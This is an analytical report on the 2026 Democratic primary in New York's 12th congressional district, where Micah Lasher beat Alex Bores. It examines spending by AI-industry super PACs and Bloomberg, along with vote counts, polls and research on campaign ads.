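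City & State (2026) reported that the super PAC had spent $4.3 million by April. By the June 4 debate, outside groups had spent more than $7.5 million supporting Lasher, though that total may include other donors' money. After the vote, Gothamist put Bloomberg's contribution at $10 million, citing FEC records. That is consistent with the race's total of more than $39 million, since the AI groups' $27 million and Bloomberg's $10 million leave about $2 million for everyone else.

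Bloomberg gave twice what he had reportedly planned, and more than Think Big spent against Bores. His money makes Lasher's attacks in the first debate look selective. By that night, outside groups had spent $6.3 million supporting Bores and more than that supporting Lasher. They had also spent $4.1 million opposing Bores, but only $129,000 opposing Lasher. Outside spending in support of Bores overtook spending in support of Lasher later in June.

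Lasher could answer that Bloomberg was not trying to shape AI law, while Bores's biggest backers wanted to influence the rules he proposed to write. The difference was real, but voters who objected to billionaires buying elections had reason to object to both campaigns.

Micah Lasher's campaign website had a page of messages for voters, which is a legal way to guide a friendly super PAC's ads. The campaign acknowledged the awkwardness there, writing that Lasher had written legislation to stop outside super PAC spending because he "believes pages like this shouldn't exist". It then made the case for him, mentioning the support of Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul.

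### Unions for Bores, and a neutral mayor

Organized labor gave Bores his strongest institutional support. The state AFL-CIO and the main teachers' union backed him, and Nichols also lists the auto workers' regional branch and District Council 37, which represents city employees. LGBTQ+ groups including Equality New York and the Stonewall Democrats of New York endorsed him too. So did Carolyn Maloney, a former member of Congress from the East Side, whose support gave him a counterweight to Nadler.

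In May, Our Revolution, a group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, also endorsed Bores. Bores thought AI regulation was a big part of the reason, since Sanders had been warning about AI's effect on workers. It was an odd match on Israel, because Bores opposed cutting off offensive weapons to the country. He said his supporters disagreed with each other, and with him, on some issues.

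Neither front-runner won the endorsement of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, which might have moved left-wing voters. Bores said he would "love to have" it but didn't expect Mamdani to get involved. He also criticized the mayor for suggesting that the city review its relationship with Cornell Tech, a local graduate school, over the school's partnership with an Israeli university. City Council Speaker Julie Menin, who lives in the district, stayed neutral too, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

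### How much voters cared about AI

In 2026 polls, many Americans were worried about AI and wanted more regulation, but few considered it one of the most important issues. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Nichols cites polling in which half of Americans feared AI would put someone they knew out of work, and a Johns Hopkins University survey in which more than 70 percent wanted the right to deal with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings.

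Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of the Democratic analyst David Shor, asked more than 6,000 people about the importance of different issues. AI had risen more than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39, Rogelberg reported. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told her he wasn't convinced that AI was a top priority for voters. His trade group had lobbied against the RAISE Act, so he had a reason to play the issue down, but the poll ranking supports his view.

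The ranking may understate the concern somewhat. A voter who fears losing a job to AI might name the economy as the top issue, and one who is angry about a new data center might name electricity bills. The polls were also national, and voters in few other places had heard as much about AI as those in NY-12. Bores called his campaign "a live focus group" and said people told him they were "terrified" by how fast the technology was changing their lives. But a candidate known for AI regulation will hear from people who care about it.

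The candidates' arguments about AI were also largely about money. Lasher and Schlossberg talked about who was funding Bores, Bores talked about who was trying to defeat him, and few of the reported exchanges went into detail about what any of them would do in Congress. The Nation (2026) wrote that neither AI camp wanted "particularly muscular" regulation. A voter who wanted strict rules for the industry still had to choose between Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Lasher, who co-sponsored it.

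## The vote of June 23, 2026

The polls closed at 9 p.m., and the first returns were close enough to suggest a late result, West Side Spirit reported. Lasher then pulled away, and the Associated Press called the race for him just after 10 p.m. Bores conceded within minutes.

The contest was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to figures from the ad-tracking company AdImpact cited in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The most expensive was that year's primary in Kentucky's 4th district, in which the Republican congressman Thomas Massie lost his seat.

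### The count

Lasher won 38.9 percent of the 107,890 votes in the final count, and Bores won 34.9 percent. The table compares the final figures with those that *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) took from the local news channel NY1 late on election night.

| Candidate | Votes at 11:50 p.m. on June 23 | Final votes | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
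| Micah Lasher | 40,106 | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 35,822 | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,036 | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,266 | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,212 | 6,588 | 6.1% |

The other three candidates and write-ins shared the remaining 2,187 votes. Schlossberg, who had led several polls in the winter, finished almost 26,000 votes behind Bores. Conway came fifth, although his campaign had raised $6.6 million by June 3, more than any other candidate's.

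Most news stories reported the result as 39 percent to 35, which matches the final shares after rounding. West Side Spirit reported 34 percent for Bores on election night, probably because it dropped the decimal instead of rounding up.

The stories differed more on how much of the vote had been counted. *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026) gave the same vote totals as NY1 and said they represented 87 percent of the ballots. City & State reported that 98 percent of scanners, the machines that read paper ballots at polling places, had sent in their results. The 87 percent figure was too low, since the five leading candidates already had about 95 percent of their eventual votes. Officials counted the rest later. Ballots counted later usually include some mail ballots and the affidavit ballots of people whose names were missing from the voter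 list at their polling place.

The later ballots added 1,834 votes for Lasher and 1,815 for Bores, so Lasher's lead grew by only 19 votes, from 4,284 to 4,303.

Lasher's final lead of 4,303 votes was 4.0 percent of the total. Bores would have won by one vote if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had switched to him, because each switch would have cut the lead by two. Those voters were about 2 percent of everyone who voted, or one in every 19 or 20 of Lasher's supporters. Bores could also have won with 4,304 more votes from people who stayed home or voted for neither man.

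The other six candidates, including Schlossberg, Schwalbe and Conway, received 28,147 votes between them. If all of those voters had been required to choose between the top two, as in a runoff, Bores would have needed 16,226 of them, or about 58 percent, to beat Lasher. The ballots don't show whether he would have won that share.

### Turnout and the early vote

About 18,000 more people voted than in the 2022 primary, an increase of 20 percent. The increase does not show how many people the AI super PACs' advertising brought to the polls, because the two elections differed in other ways. New York held its 2022 congressional primaries on August 23, two months after its primary for governor, when many Manhattan residents are away. The 2022 race also drew unusual interest because two long-serving members of Congress were competing for one seat.

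Turnout in 2026 was much lower in NY-13, the district to the north, which covers Upper Manhattan and part of the Bronx. There, 73,389 people voted in a Democratic primary that also drew national attention and in which the incumbent, Adriano Espaillat, lost.

More than a third of the NY-12 vote came in before primary day. Michael Lange, who writes about New York elections, counted 38,340 early ballots, more than in any other district (cited in The Nation, 2026). Almost half of the early voters were over 65. More early voters came from the Upper West Side than from the Upper East Side, which helped Lasher.

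Lasher's winning margin equaled about 11 percent of the early ballots. If he led the early vote, which ended on June 21, by more than about 11 points, then Bores won the rest of the vote and Lasher owed his victory to early voters. A smaller early lead would mean that Lasher won the rest of the vote too.

### Where the votes came from

Lasher comfortably won the Upper West Side, his home ground and Nadler's. Turnout there appears to have been well above the NY-12 average. In the primary held the same day to choose Lasher's successor in the Assembly, Eli Northrup defeated Stephanie Ruskay, and Saltonstall and Seltz reported just over 25,000 votes for the two candidates combined. New York has 150 Assembly districts and 26 congressional districts, so a congressional district has nearly six times as many people as an Assembly district. At the average turnout in NY-12, an area the size of Lasher's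 Assembly district would have produced about 19,000 votes. The comparison is rough because part of his Assembly district lies north of NY-12.

Lasher won many precincts on the Upper East Side, Bores's home base, that observers had expected Bores to carry. Lasher led by only 4,303 votes across the district and would have lost the primary if Bores had won the neighborhood by a wide margin.

Bores did best in the younger parts of the district. He won Midtown, Kips Bay on the East Side, and Hudson Yards, a development of new towers on the far West Side. His support ran across the middle of Manhattan, while Lasher was strong on both sides of Central Park. Age seems to have divided voters at least as much as which side of the park they lived on.

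Lasher's support was also more concentrated. He took between 60 and 70 percent in his best precincts, leaving aside any where he won every vote, which were presumably tiny. Bores didn't reach 60 percent in any precinct, and he won some with less than 30 percent.

Both men had tried to win votes on the other's side of town. Lasher opened a campaign office across the street from Stuyvesant Town, a huge apartment complex on the East Side, and Bores canvassed parents at drop-off outside an Upper West Side elementary school, according to West Side Spirit. Tara Innes, a volunteer for Lasher who lived in Stuyvesant Town, told Campbell and Wuthmann that she thought Lasher knew the most about policy and would be the most effective of the candidates.

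### Compared with Nadler and Maloney

In 2022, as in 2026, the West Side's candidate beat the East Side's. Nadler defeated Maloney in a landslide, and the contest was over less than an hour after the polls closed, as West Side Spirit's *Easy Nadler Win Settles East-West Face-Off* (2022) reported. He won even though Maloney already represented 61 percent of the new district's population and he represented 39 percent, according to Daily Kos data cited in Ballotpedia's *Nadler defeats Maloney in final incumbent-vs.-incumbent primary* (2022).

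Nadler could hardly have won 55 percent of the vote from that starting point without the support of many of Maloney's constituents. Four years later, Lasher similarly added part of the Upper East Side to a secure base on the Upper West Side. City & State listed the West Side first among the winners of the 2026 primary, ahead of Bloomberg and Lasher.

The 2026 race was far closer, however. Lasher beat Bores by four points, while Nadler had beaten Maloney by 31 in 2022. Fewer people voted in 2022, but Nadler received nearly 50,000 votes, compared with about 42,000 for Lasher. Bores received about 38,000, compared with roughly 22,000 for Maloney.

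These differences are poor evidence of whether the West Side's advantage has weakened. Nadler had been in Congress for three decades and had chaired the House Judiciary Committee, while Lasher was in his first term in the Assembly. Lasher also faced a larger number of well-known rivals. Apart from Maloney, Nadler's only serious opponent was Suraj Patel, an attorney who took about 19 percent. The comparison does show that a candidate from the West Side had a good chance of winning NY-12 before any AI group spent money there, and that Bores came much closer to overcoming that advantage than Maloney had.

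### The speeches

Bores spoke first, at the Freehand Hotel on Lexington Avenue, near Gramercy Park, and began by congratulating Lasher. West Side Spirit reported that when someone at the back started to boo, Bores stopped it with a laugh and called Lasher a dedicated public servant who would represent the district well. The tone was much friendlier than in the June debates.

Bores told his supporters that they had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten". According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, he said he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI", but that some of the world's most powerful people had "wanted to make me an example".

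The first part of this is hard to reconcile with his statement in May that AI was one of his main reasons for leaving Albany.

Lasher arrived at his party at Jacob's Pickles, a restaurant on the Upper West Side, at about 10:20 p.m. Nadler, who was there with several other officials, called him "a worthy successor". Hochul made a surprise appearance and joked about how many ideas Lasher had brought her when he was her policy director.

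Most of Lasher's speech was about Trump and the Democratic Party. He said he wanted to "revamp and recharge" a party that had failed to meet the moment, and turn it into a real opposition to "the madman in the White House". He told West Side Spirit's parent company, Straus News, that Democrats needed a plan for how they would use a House majority, especially for investigations. He also said he was proud to represent the most Jewish congressional district in the country, Strauss reported, and thanked the rabbis and other Jewish community leaders who had helped him.

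He then addressed "the two big A.I. companies" that had taken "such an unusual interest" in the seat. He told them "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

The line treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, which his debate attacks had not always done. It also repeated a simplification from the debates, because people and groups linked to the two companies had paid for the ads, but neither company had openly done so.

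Lasher gave up little by promising independence from both companies. The AI groups had spent their money for or against Bores, so Lasher owed none of them for ads promoting him. The promise also committed him to little, since he did not say in that passage which AI rules he would support or oppose.

Lasher's supporters preferred to talk about his personality. He describes himself as a nerd, and City Council member Gale Brewer told Straus News it was "great to have a nerd win".

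### The general election

Lasher won the seat on November 3 with roughly 77 percent of the vote to 20 percent for the Republican, Caroline Shinkle, an attorney from Midtown. Most of the rest went to two independents, the political scientist Wilneida Negron and Karen Ortiz, a former administrative judge at the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints.

*Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York* (Campbell, 2026) reported the result that night but was mainly about three candidates Mayor Mamdani had endorsed, including Darializa Avila Chevalier, who had beaten Espaillat in the NY-13 primary.

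Lasher's share was slightly lower than the 80.6 percent Nadler received in 2024, even though Democratic House candidates across New York did better overall than they had that year. A small drop is unremarkable with two independents on the ballot and no incumbent.

Shinkle's campaign had spent about $113,000 by the end of September. The AI super PACs had spent more than 200 times as much on the Democratic primary. Lasher's campaign had spent $3.2 million by the end of September, nearly half of it before June 3. Lasher will take office when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

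## Whether the AI money helped or hurt Bores

Bores lost by 4.0 points after super PACs spent about $8 million attacking him and $19 million promoting him. No one has shown how he would have done without that money. Early polls suggest that the attacks made him better known and more disliked, but the polls are too few and imprecise to show whether he gained or lost votes overall.

Bores's allies say the attacks turned an obscure legislator into a contender. Leading the Future bet on the opposite, that enough attack ads would cost him votes. In the debates, Lasher and Schlossberg bet that the money spent for Bores would also hurt him, by tying him to Anthropic. More than one of these views can be right, because one voter can first hear of Bores from the same ad that turns another against him.

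### The polls

In March 2026, each AI network produced a poll that seemed to support its side. Transformer reported that Public First Action's poll had Bores leading with 20 percent, a point ahead of Lasher. In Leading the Future's poll, he had 11 percent and trailed Schlossberg by 12 points. Brad Carson of Public First said Bores's opponents had spent nearly $2 million to smear him, "and the result is that he's leading the primary".

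Public First's figures match *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), a Public Policy Polling survey from February 26 and 27. Leading the Future's figures match a survey that Schoen Cooperman Research finished on February 25. Opinion can't have moved much in a day or two. The two polls differed even more on Lasher, who had 19 percent in one and 6 percent in the other, although neither network was advertising for or against him. The gap probably reflects the firms' methods more than the ads.

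A third poll from the same week, GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), had Bores and Lasher tied at 11 percent. George Conway's campaign paid for it and declined to share the full breakdown. City & State's *Poll* (2026) cautioned that the survey probably measured mainly name recognition, because the interviewers told voters nothing about the candidates.

Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) does not name a client, though it includes extra questions about Bores but not about his rivals. Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) was for a group interested in the rebuilding of Penn Station. Emerson College Polling worked for the television station PIX11. A Politico article, *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), mentioned two private polls from mid-May that showed Bores narrowly ahead, one for Conway's campaign and one for a pro-Bores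 super PAC. Conway's was probably GQR's second poll, and the other may be Tavern Research's.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sample | Margin of error | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | ±5.7 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% | Unconfirmed |
| Feb. 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | ±5.7 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% | Leading the Future |
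| Feb. 25–Mar. 2 | GQR | 500 | ±4.4 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% | Conway's campaign |
| Feb. 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | 608 | Not given | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% | Public First Action |
| Mar. 9–13 | Hart Research Associates | 404 | ±5.0 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 28% | Not stated |
| Apr. 16–22 | Honan | 300 | ±5.6 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% | Grand Penn Community Alliance |
| May 6–9 | Hart | 400 | ±5.0 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% | Not stated |
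| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 910 | ±4.1 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% | Possibly a pro-Bores super PAC |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 500 | ±4.4 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, with minor candidates | Conway's campaign |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling | 425 | ±4.8 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% | PIX11 |

Several poll sponsors had a stake in the race, so the published polls may not be typical. One news aggregator's item, *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*, credited the Public Policy Polling figures to Dream NYC instead of Public First Action, and both groups supported Bores.

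Pollsters also treated undecided voters differently. Among people who chose one of the four best-known candidates, Bores had about 32 percent in both a mid-May GQR poll and an Emerson poll two days later. Among all voters, his support appeared to fall sharply, from 26 percent to 20 percent, because 20 percent of GQR's voters were undecided or backed a minor candidate, compared with 37 percent of Emerson's.

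Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. In GQR's polls, Bores rose from 11 to 26 percent between late February and mid-May while Lasher rose from 11 to 23, so Bores gained three points on him. In Hart's polls, Bores rose from 19 to 21 percent between March and May while Lasher rose from 14 to 20, so Bores lost four points to him. With samples this small, chance alone can move the gap between two candidates by 7 or 8 points from one poll to the next, so neither change is good evidence of a real shift.

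Bores's rise in GQR's polls is too large to be chance, but Lasher rose almost as much in the same polls without help from the AI groups. Lasher did have help from Michael Bloomberg's super PAC, so comparing the two candidates doesn't isolate the effect of the AI money.

None of these polls shows how Bores stood before the attacks. The first poll in the table began 11 weeks after Leading the Future named him as its target, and Think Big had already spent about $450,000 against him by then.

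### Whether the attacks made him a contender

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, made the strongest claim that the AI money helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

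Bores's only single-digit figure in the table is 9 percent in early February, more than two months after the network began its campaign. Calvin may have seen an earlier private poll. But even if he is right about where Bores started, Lasher rose from 8 percent in the same February poll to finish with 39 percent, without any AI super PAC attacking him. Many voters had barely heard of either man in the winter, so any serious candidate had room to rise.

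Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported that other supporters of regulation argued the industry's campaign may have made voters who knew about it more likely to back Bores. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress dismissed this argument, telling Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

Some people outside Bores's camp thought the attacks were helping him. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, said in May that he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was "in cahoots with him". He said Bores had gained a national platform and was better known in the district than ever. Representative Pat Ryan, the first sitting member of New York's delegation to endorse Bores, did so partly because of the AI debate and said the spending was "10x backfiring".

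In two polls, more voters had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, but the whole difference was in unfavorable opinions. In Public Policy Polling's February survey, 25 percent of voters had a favorable opinion of each man, while 19 percent had an unfavorable opinion of Bores and 9 percent had one of Lasher. In Hart's March poll, 37 percent felt positive about each man, while 17 percent felt negative about Bores and 6 percent about Lasher.

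These figures are the best public evidence against the idea that the attacks were simply free publicity, and the first set comes from a poll that Bores's own allies paid for. They don't prove that the ads caused the dislike, because news organizations were also reporting on his years at Palantir and some voters may have disliked him for other reasons. Honan's April poll doesn't fit the pattern. In it, 42 percent of respondents viewed Bores favorably and 42 percent unfavorably, while Lasher's figures were 38 percent each.

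In Hart's March poll, 56 percent of Bores's supporters said they backed him strongly, compared with 46 percent of Lasher's and 39 percent of Schlossberg's. Among voters who knew all four leading candidates, Bores led Lasher by 38 percent to 24. People who learned about the whole field may have preferred him, but Hart does not give the size of this group, and it can't have been large because 57 percent of voters couldn't rate Lasher. People who follow a primary that closely in March also differ from those who start paying attention later.

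The same problem affects the Bores campaign's private polling, in which voters who had heard attacks on him were more likely to support him. According to Public Policy Polling, 36 percent of voters aged 45 or under had recently heard a lot about Bores, compared with 25 percent of those over 65, and men had heard more than women. Younger voters and men also liked him much more. If these groups already liked him for other reasons, voters who had heard attacks would be more likely to support him even if every ad lost him votes.

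The attacks may have helped Bores less directly, by bringing in money for him. Chris Larsen and the Public First network both presented their spending as a response to the campaign against him, so Leading the Future's decision to target Bores could have helped him overall even if its ads hurt him. How much it helped depends on how much Public First would have spent anyway to support Bores as the author of the RAISE Act.

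### Signs that the attacks hurt

In late February, Public Policy Polling asked voters whether what they had recently seen, heard or read about Bores was positive or negative. Of those who answered, 56 percent said mostly negative, 9 percent said mostly positive and 28 percent said a mix. The published results don't make clear whether everyone polled answered or only those who had heard something about him.

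Hart asked a similar question two weeks later and got less negative results. In its poll of likely voters, 20 percent had heard mostly negative information about Bores in the past few weeks, 14 percent mostly positive and 7 percent a mix. Groups had by then spent about three times as much attacking Bores as supporting him, so more negative than positive information was to be expected. But 53 percent could not recall hearing anything about him, even after nearly $2 million in attacks.

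Bores's biggest weakness was among older voters. In Public Policy Polling's survey, 40 percent of voters aged 45 or under viewed him favorably and 10 percent unfavorably, while among those over 65 it was 15 percent favorably and 26 percent unfavorably. He had the support of 31 percent of the younger group but only 10 percent of the older one. This was a serious problem because almost half of the district's early voters were over 65.

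In both age groups, 58 percent said what they had been hearing was mostly negative, so television ads, which reach older people most, don't easily explain the difference between the groups. The attacks may have worked only on older voters, or younger voters may have liked a 35-year-old with a computer science degree from the start, and the poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bores's campaign seems to have known about the problem. Politico reported in May that the campaign used a public page of messages for friendly super PACs to say it especially wanted to reach seniors, women over 55 and progressives. Public Policy Polling had found that more women viewed him unfavorably than favorably, by 23 percent to 18, while men viewed him favorably by 36 to 15. Emerson found a similar divide in May, with men preferring him to Lasher by 27 percent to 19 and women preferring Lasher by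 24 to 15.

Heavy spending against a candidate does not always defeat them. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, pointed Politico to the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Illinois. A crypto-backed group spent $10 million there against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who won by close to 100,000 votes. But Governor J.B. Pritzker spent heavily to support her. Her win shows that a candidate with wealthy backers can survive such an attack, but, like the NY-12 result, it doesn't show how much the attack itself affected the vote.

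Calvin took Leading the Future's silence after the primary as a sign that its leaders knew they had not caused Bores's defeat. This is weak evidence, because the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and the network therefore had little to celebrate even if its ads had worked.

### Anthropic's name on the friendly money

The claim that the pro-Bores money hurt him is the hardest of the three to test, because the published results of these polls include no question about Anthropic or Larsen. The main evidence for it is that his rivals and Think Big kept attacking him over the money.

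The timing offers some support for the idea that the money spent for Bores hurt him. Three of the four polls from May had him slightly ahead of Lasher, but he lost by four points. He may have lost ground in June, when spending for him peaked and his rivals were attacking him over it. But at least one of those three polls, and possibly all, came from sponsors with an interest in the race. Emerson's poll for a television station already had Lasher ahead by two points before most of the pro-Bores money arrived.

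Leading the Future also undercut its own version of this claim. Its spokesperson, Josh Vlasto, told Politico in May that "any support that Alex Bores has" came from the money that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds had put into backing him. If that was true, the money was winning him votes. Alyssa Cass, a spokesperson for Bores, replied that Vlasto was accusing teachers, union workers and LGBTQ+ advocates of being tricked into supporting Bores.

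The $19 million of favorable advertising more plausibly helped Bores than hurt him. The main criticism of the ads was about who paid for them, and it is hard to believe that this lost him more votes than the ads won. But the money probably helped him less than the same amount from another source would have, because he was asking voters to stand up to tech billionaires and the criticism made him a less convincing messenger.

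### The last month

The AI super PACs reported roughly $17 million of their spending after June 4, so the last month of the race is the best period for judging the combined effect of both sides' spending. Among voters who backed either Bores or Lasher, Bores had 48 percent in Emerson's mid-May poll and 47 percent in the election. Each man's overall share grew by about three-quarters between the poll and the election, as undecided voters chose a candidate and support for Schlossberg stayed flat.

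The close match could be luck. The May figure is based on fewer than 200 people who chose one of the two men, so the true figure could easily have been 7 points higher or lower. If the match is real, it suggests that the late spending did little to change the two front-runners' relative support. The ads for and against Bores may have canceled out, or the ads for him may have offset Lasher's gains from other causes.

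A poll of older voters supports the same conclusion. Siena Research Institute interviewed 416 registered Democrats aged 50 and over between May 27 and June 1 for AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans. Lasher led Bores by 32 percent to 21, and Schlossberg had 9, with a margin of error of 5 points.

In Hart's March sample, 62 percent of likely voters were 50 or older. If the electorate had the same age mix and Lasher kept his 11-point lead among older voters, a four-point loss overall would mean that Bores won younger voters by about 7 points. He had led by 9 points among voters aged 45 or under in Public Policy Polling's February survey. The estimate is rough, because a fifth of AARP's respondents were still undecided, but it comes close to the actual result without assuming that the June ads had any effect.

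### What studies of campaign ads have found

Political scientists have mostly studied ads in general elections, where they tend to find small effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns randomly chose which voters to contact. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most people have already settled on a party by the time a campaign reaches them in the fall. Kalla and Broockman did find evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help people choose.

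In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), a study of elections from 2000 to 2018, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television ads moved votes much more in races for lower offices than in presidential elections. The ads worked mainly by changing people's minds, not by bringing more supporters to the polls. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so they are more likely to learn something new from an ad. NY-12 voters knew little about either front-runner, so ads should have had more effect than usual.

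Any one ad still probably has a small effect. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Attack ads did not work noticeably better than positive ones, nor did ads shown during the primaries work noticeably better than those shown in the fall.

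The margin in NY-12 was small too. Bores would have won if about 2 percent of the voters had switched to him from Lasher. That is only about three times the average effect of a single presidential ad, and many NY-12 voters saw dozens of ads about candidates they hardly knew. The fifth showing of an ad does less than the first, but either side's campaign could plausibly have moved enough votes to matter.

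Ad effects also fade quickly. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw (2011) persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign to vary its television advertising at random between media markets early in 2006. In *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, they estimated that a heavy week of ads raised Perry's support by about five points, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later. If NY-12 voters were similar, Think Big's winter ads had little direct effect by June, although voters could still have heard the charges about Palantir in debates and news coverage.

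Timing should then have favored Bores, whose allies spent about 2.4 times as much as his opponents and built almost all of that lead in the last two weeks. If their ads moved even half as many votes per dollar as the attack ads did, the AI money helped him on balance. The actual break-even ratio is probably somewhat higher, because his allies' last few million dollars paid for ads that people had already seen many times, and more than a third of voters cast their ballots early.

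*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) found that when one candidate in a three-way race attacked another, the third candidate gained. Think Big had no candidate of its own in NY-12, so Lasher could benefit from its ads without voters blaming him for them.

### Lasher's other advantages

Lasher could have beaten Bores without the AI money. He had his West Side base, and Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026). Lasher was already well ahead in prediction markets when Transformer compared the two networks' polls in March, and Rogelberg wrote afterwards that Lasher had been expected to win. The market prices could have reflected the promised attacks on Bores, but most of the money on both sides had yet to arrive.

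The effect of Bloomberg's $10 million is hard to separate from that of the AI money, because his super PAC was advertising for Lasher in the same months. By April, it had spent more for Lasher than the AI groups had spent for Bores. Lasher rose from 11 to 23 percent in GQR's polls over the same period.

Schlossberg's decline probably helped Lasher more than Bores. GQR's polls showed Schlossberg falling from 25 percent to 14 between late February and mid-May, and Hart's showed him falling from 22 to 17. In Public Policy Polling's survey, he did best among voters over 65, with 23 percent, and better among women than men. Bores was weakest in those groups, and Lasher did comparatively well in them. The published polls don't include second choices, so they don't show where Schlossberg's former supporters went.

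For many voters, AI may not have been the deciding issue. In a Siena poll for AARP, 49 percent of older Democrats chose threats to democracy as the issue that mattered most to their vote. AI was not on the list, but only 3 percent said they didn't know or declined to choose. A voter thinking mainly about Trump might reasonably have preferred the candidate Nadler had chosen, because Nadler chaired the House Judiciary Committee during both of Trump's first-term impeachments.

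### The cost per vote

The AI groups spent about $254 for every vote cast in the primary, or about $270 if the higher total from December is correct. The groups supporting Bores spent about $512 for each vote he received. Bloomberg's $10 million comes to about $238 for each of Lasher's votes.

These averages don't show what it cost to change a vote, because most of Bores's 37,637 voters would presumably have chosen him anyway. If the $19 million won him 10,000 extra votes, each cost about $1,900. If it won him 2,000, each cost more than $9,000.

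By the same arithmetic, the attacks could have decided the race even if they were very inefficient. Think Big's $8.16 million would have been enough if it moved one voter from Bores to Lasher for every $3,800 spent. If the voters it put off stayed home or chose someone else, it needed to turn away one for every $1,900. Either result would be an extremely poor return by the standards of ordinary campaigning.

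### What would settle it

A randomized trial would have given the clearest answer. Think Big could have left a random group of voters off its mailing list and compared their support for Bores with everyone else's. Jobs and Democracy PAC could have done the same with its mail or streaming ads. Each trial would have measured one side's effect. A trial that withheld both sides' ads from some voters could have measured the combined effect.

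To reliably detect a two-point change when Bores's support was about 35 percent, such a trial would need roughly 9,000 survey responses from voters who got the ads and another 9,000 from voters who didn't. Together, that is about one-sixth of everyone who voted. Good data on voters' earlier opinions would reduce the number needed, but polls of 300 to 900 people were too small to detect a change of this size.

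Television ads are harder to study. Sides and his colleagues compared neighboring counties that received different ads because they were in different television markets. All of NY-12 is in one market, so researchers can't use that method. Matching records of what individual households watched to a survey could help, but heavy viewers tend to be older, and older voters leaned toward Lasher for other reasons.

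A survey that followed the same voters from October 2025 to June 2026 would have shown who changed their minds about Bores and when. Even a survey taken just after the vote could have asked Lasher's supporters whether they had considered Bores, what had put them off, and whether they knew who was paying for the ads on each side. People are not very good at explaining their own votes, so their answers would need some caution.

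Political groups often test ads on small panels before buying airtime, so the two networks may already have some of this evidence. Neither is known to have released test results from NY-12, and each has a reason not to, since the results could show donors that their money did little.

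## What the loss was said to signal, and what the midterms showed

Within a week of the primary, people in AI politics had offered very different accounts of what Bores's defeat meant. Most also included predictions about how candidates and donors would behave for the rest of 2026, several of which were tested in the November midterms.

### Readings from late June

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told Politico the result was "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety movement. He argued the race had shown how much money supporters of regulation could raise, and said pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He said, "We would welcome another fight like Bores," and suggested Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, a state legislator who had written an AI bill, was running for the House.

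Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores by name, and Josh Vlasto told Axios that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Two days after the vote, it announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, a Republican House candidate in Arizona. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another attack campaign like the one against Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the network had been "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians no longer seemed to fear it.

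The Verge called the fight a draw in *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026). The Information called it a "Pyrrhic victory" for Leading the Future, because the attacks had turned a race that should have been "sleepy" into national news. The race probably would have drawn attention anyway, since it was for an open Manhattan seat and a Kennedy was on the ballot, but few people outside New York would otherwise have heard of Bores. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist who works with two California congressmen, told The Information that every candidate would now face a "litmus test" of explaining how they would stop AI from replacing people.

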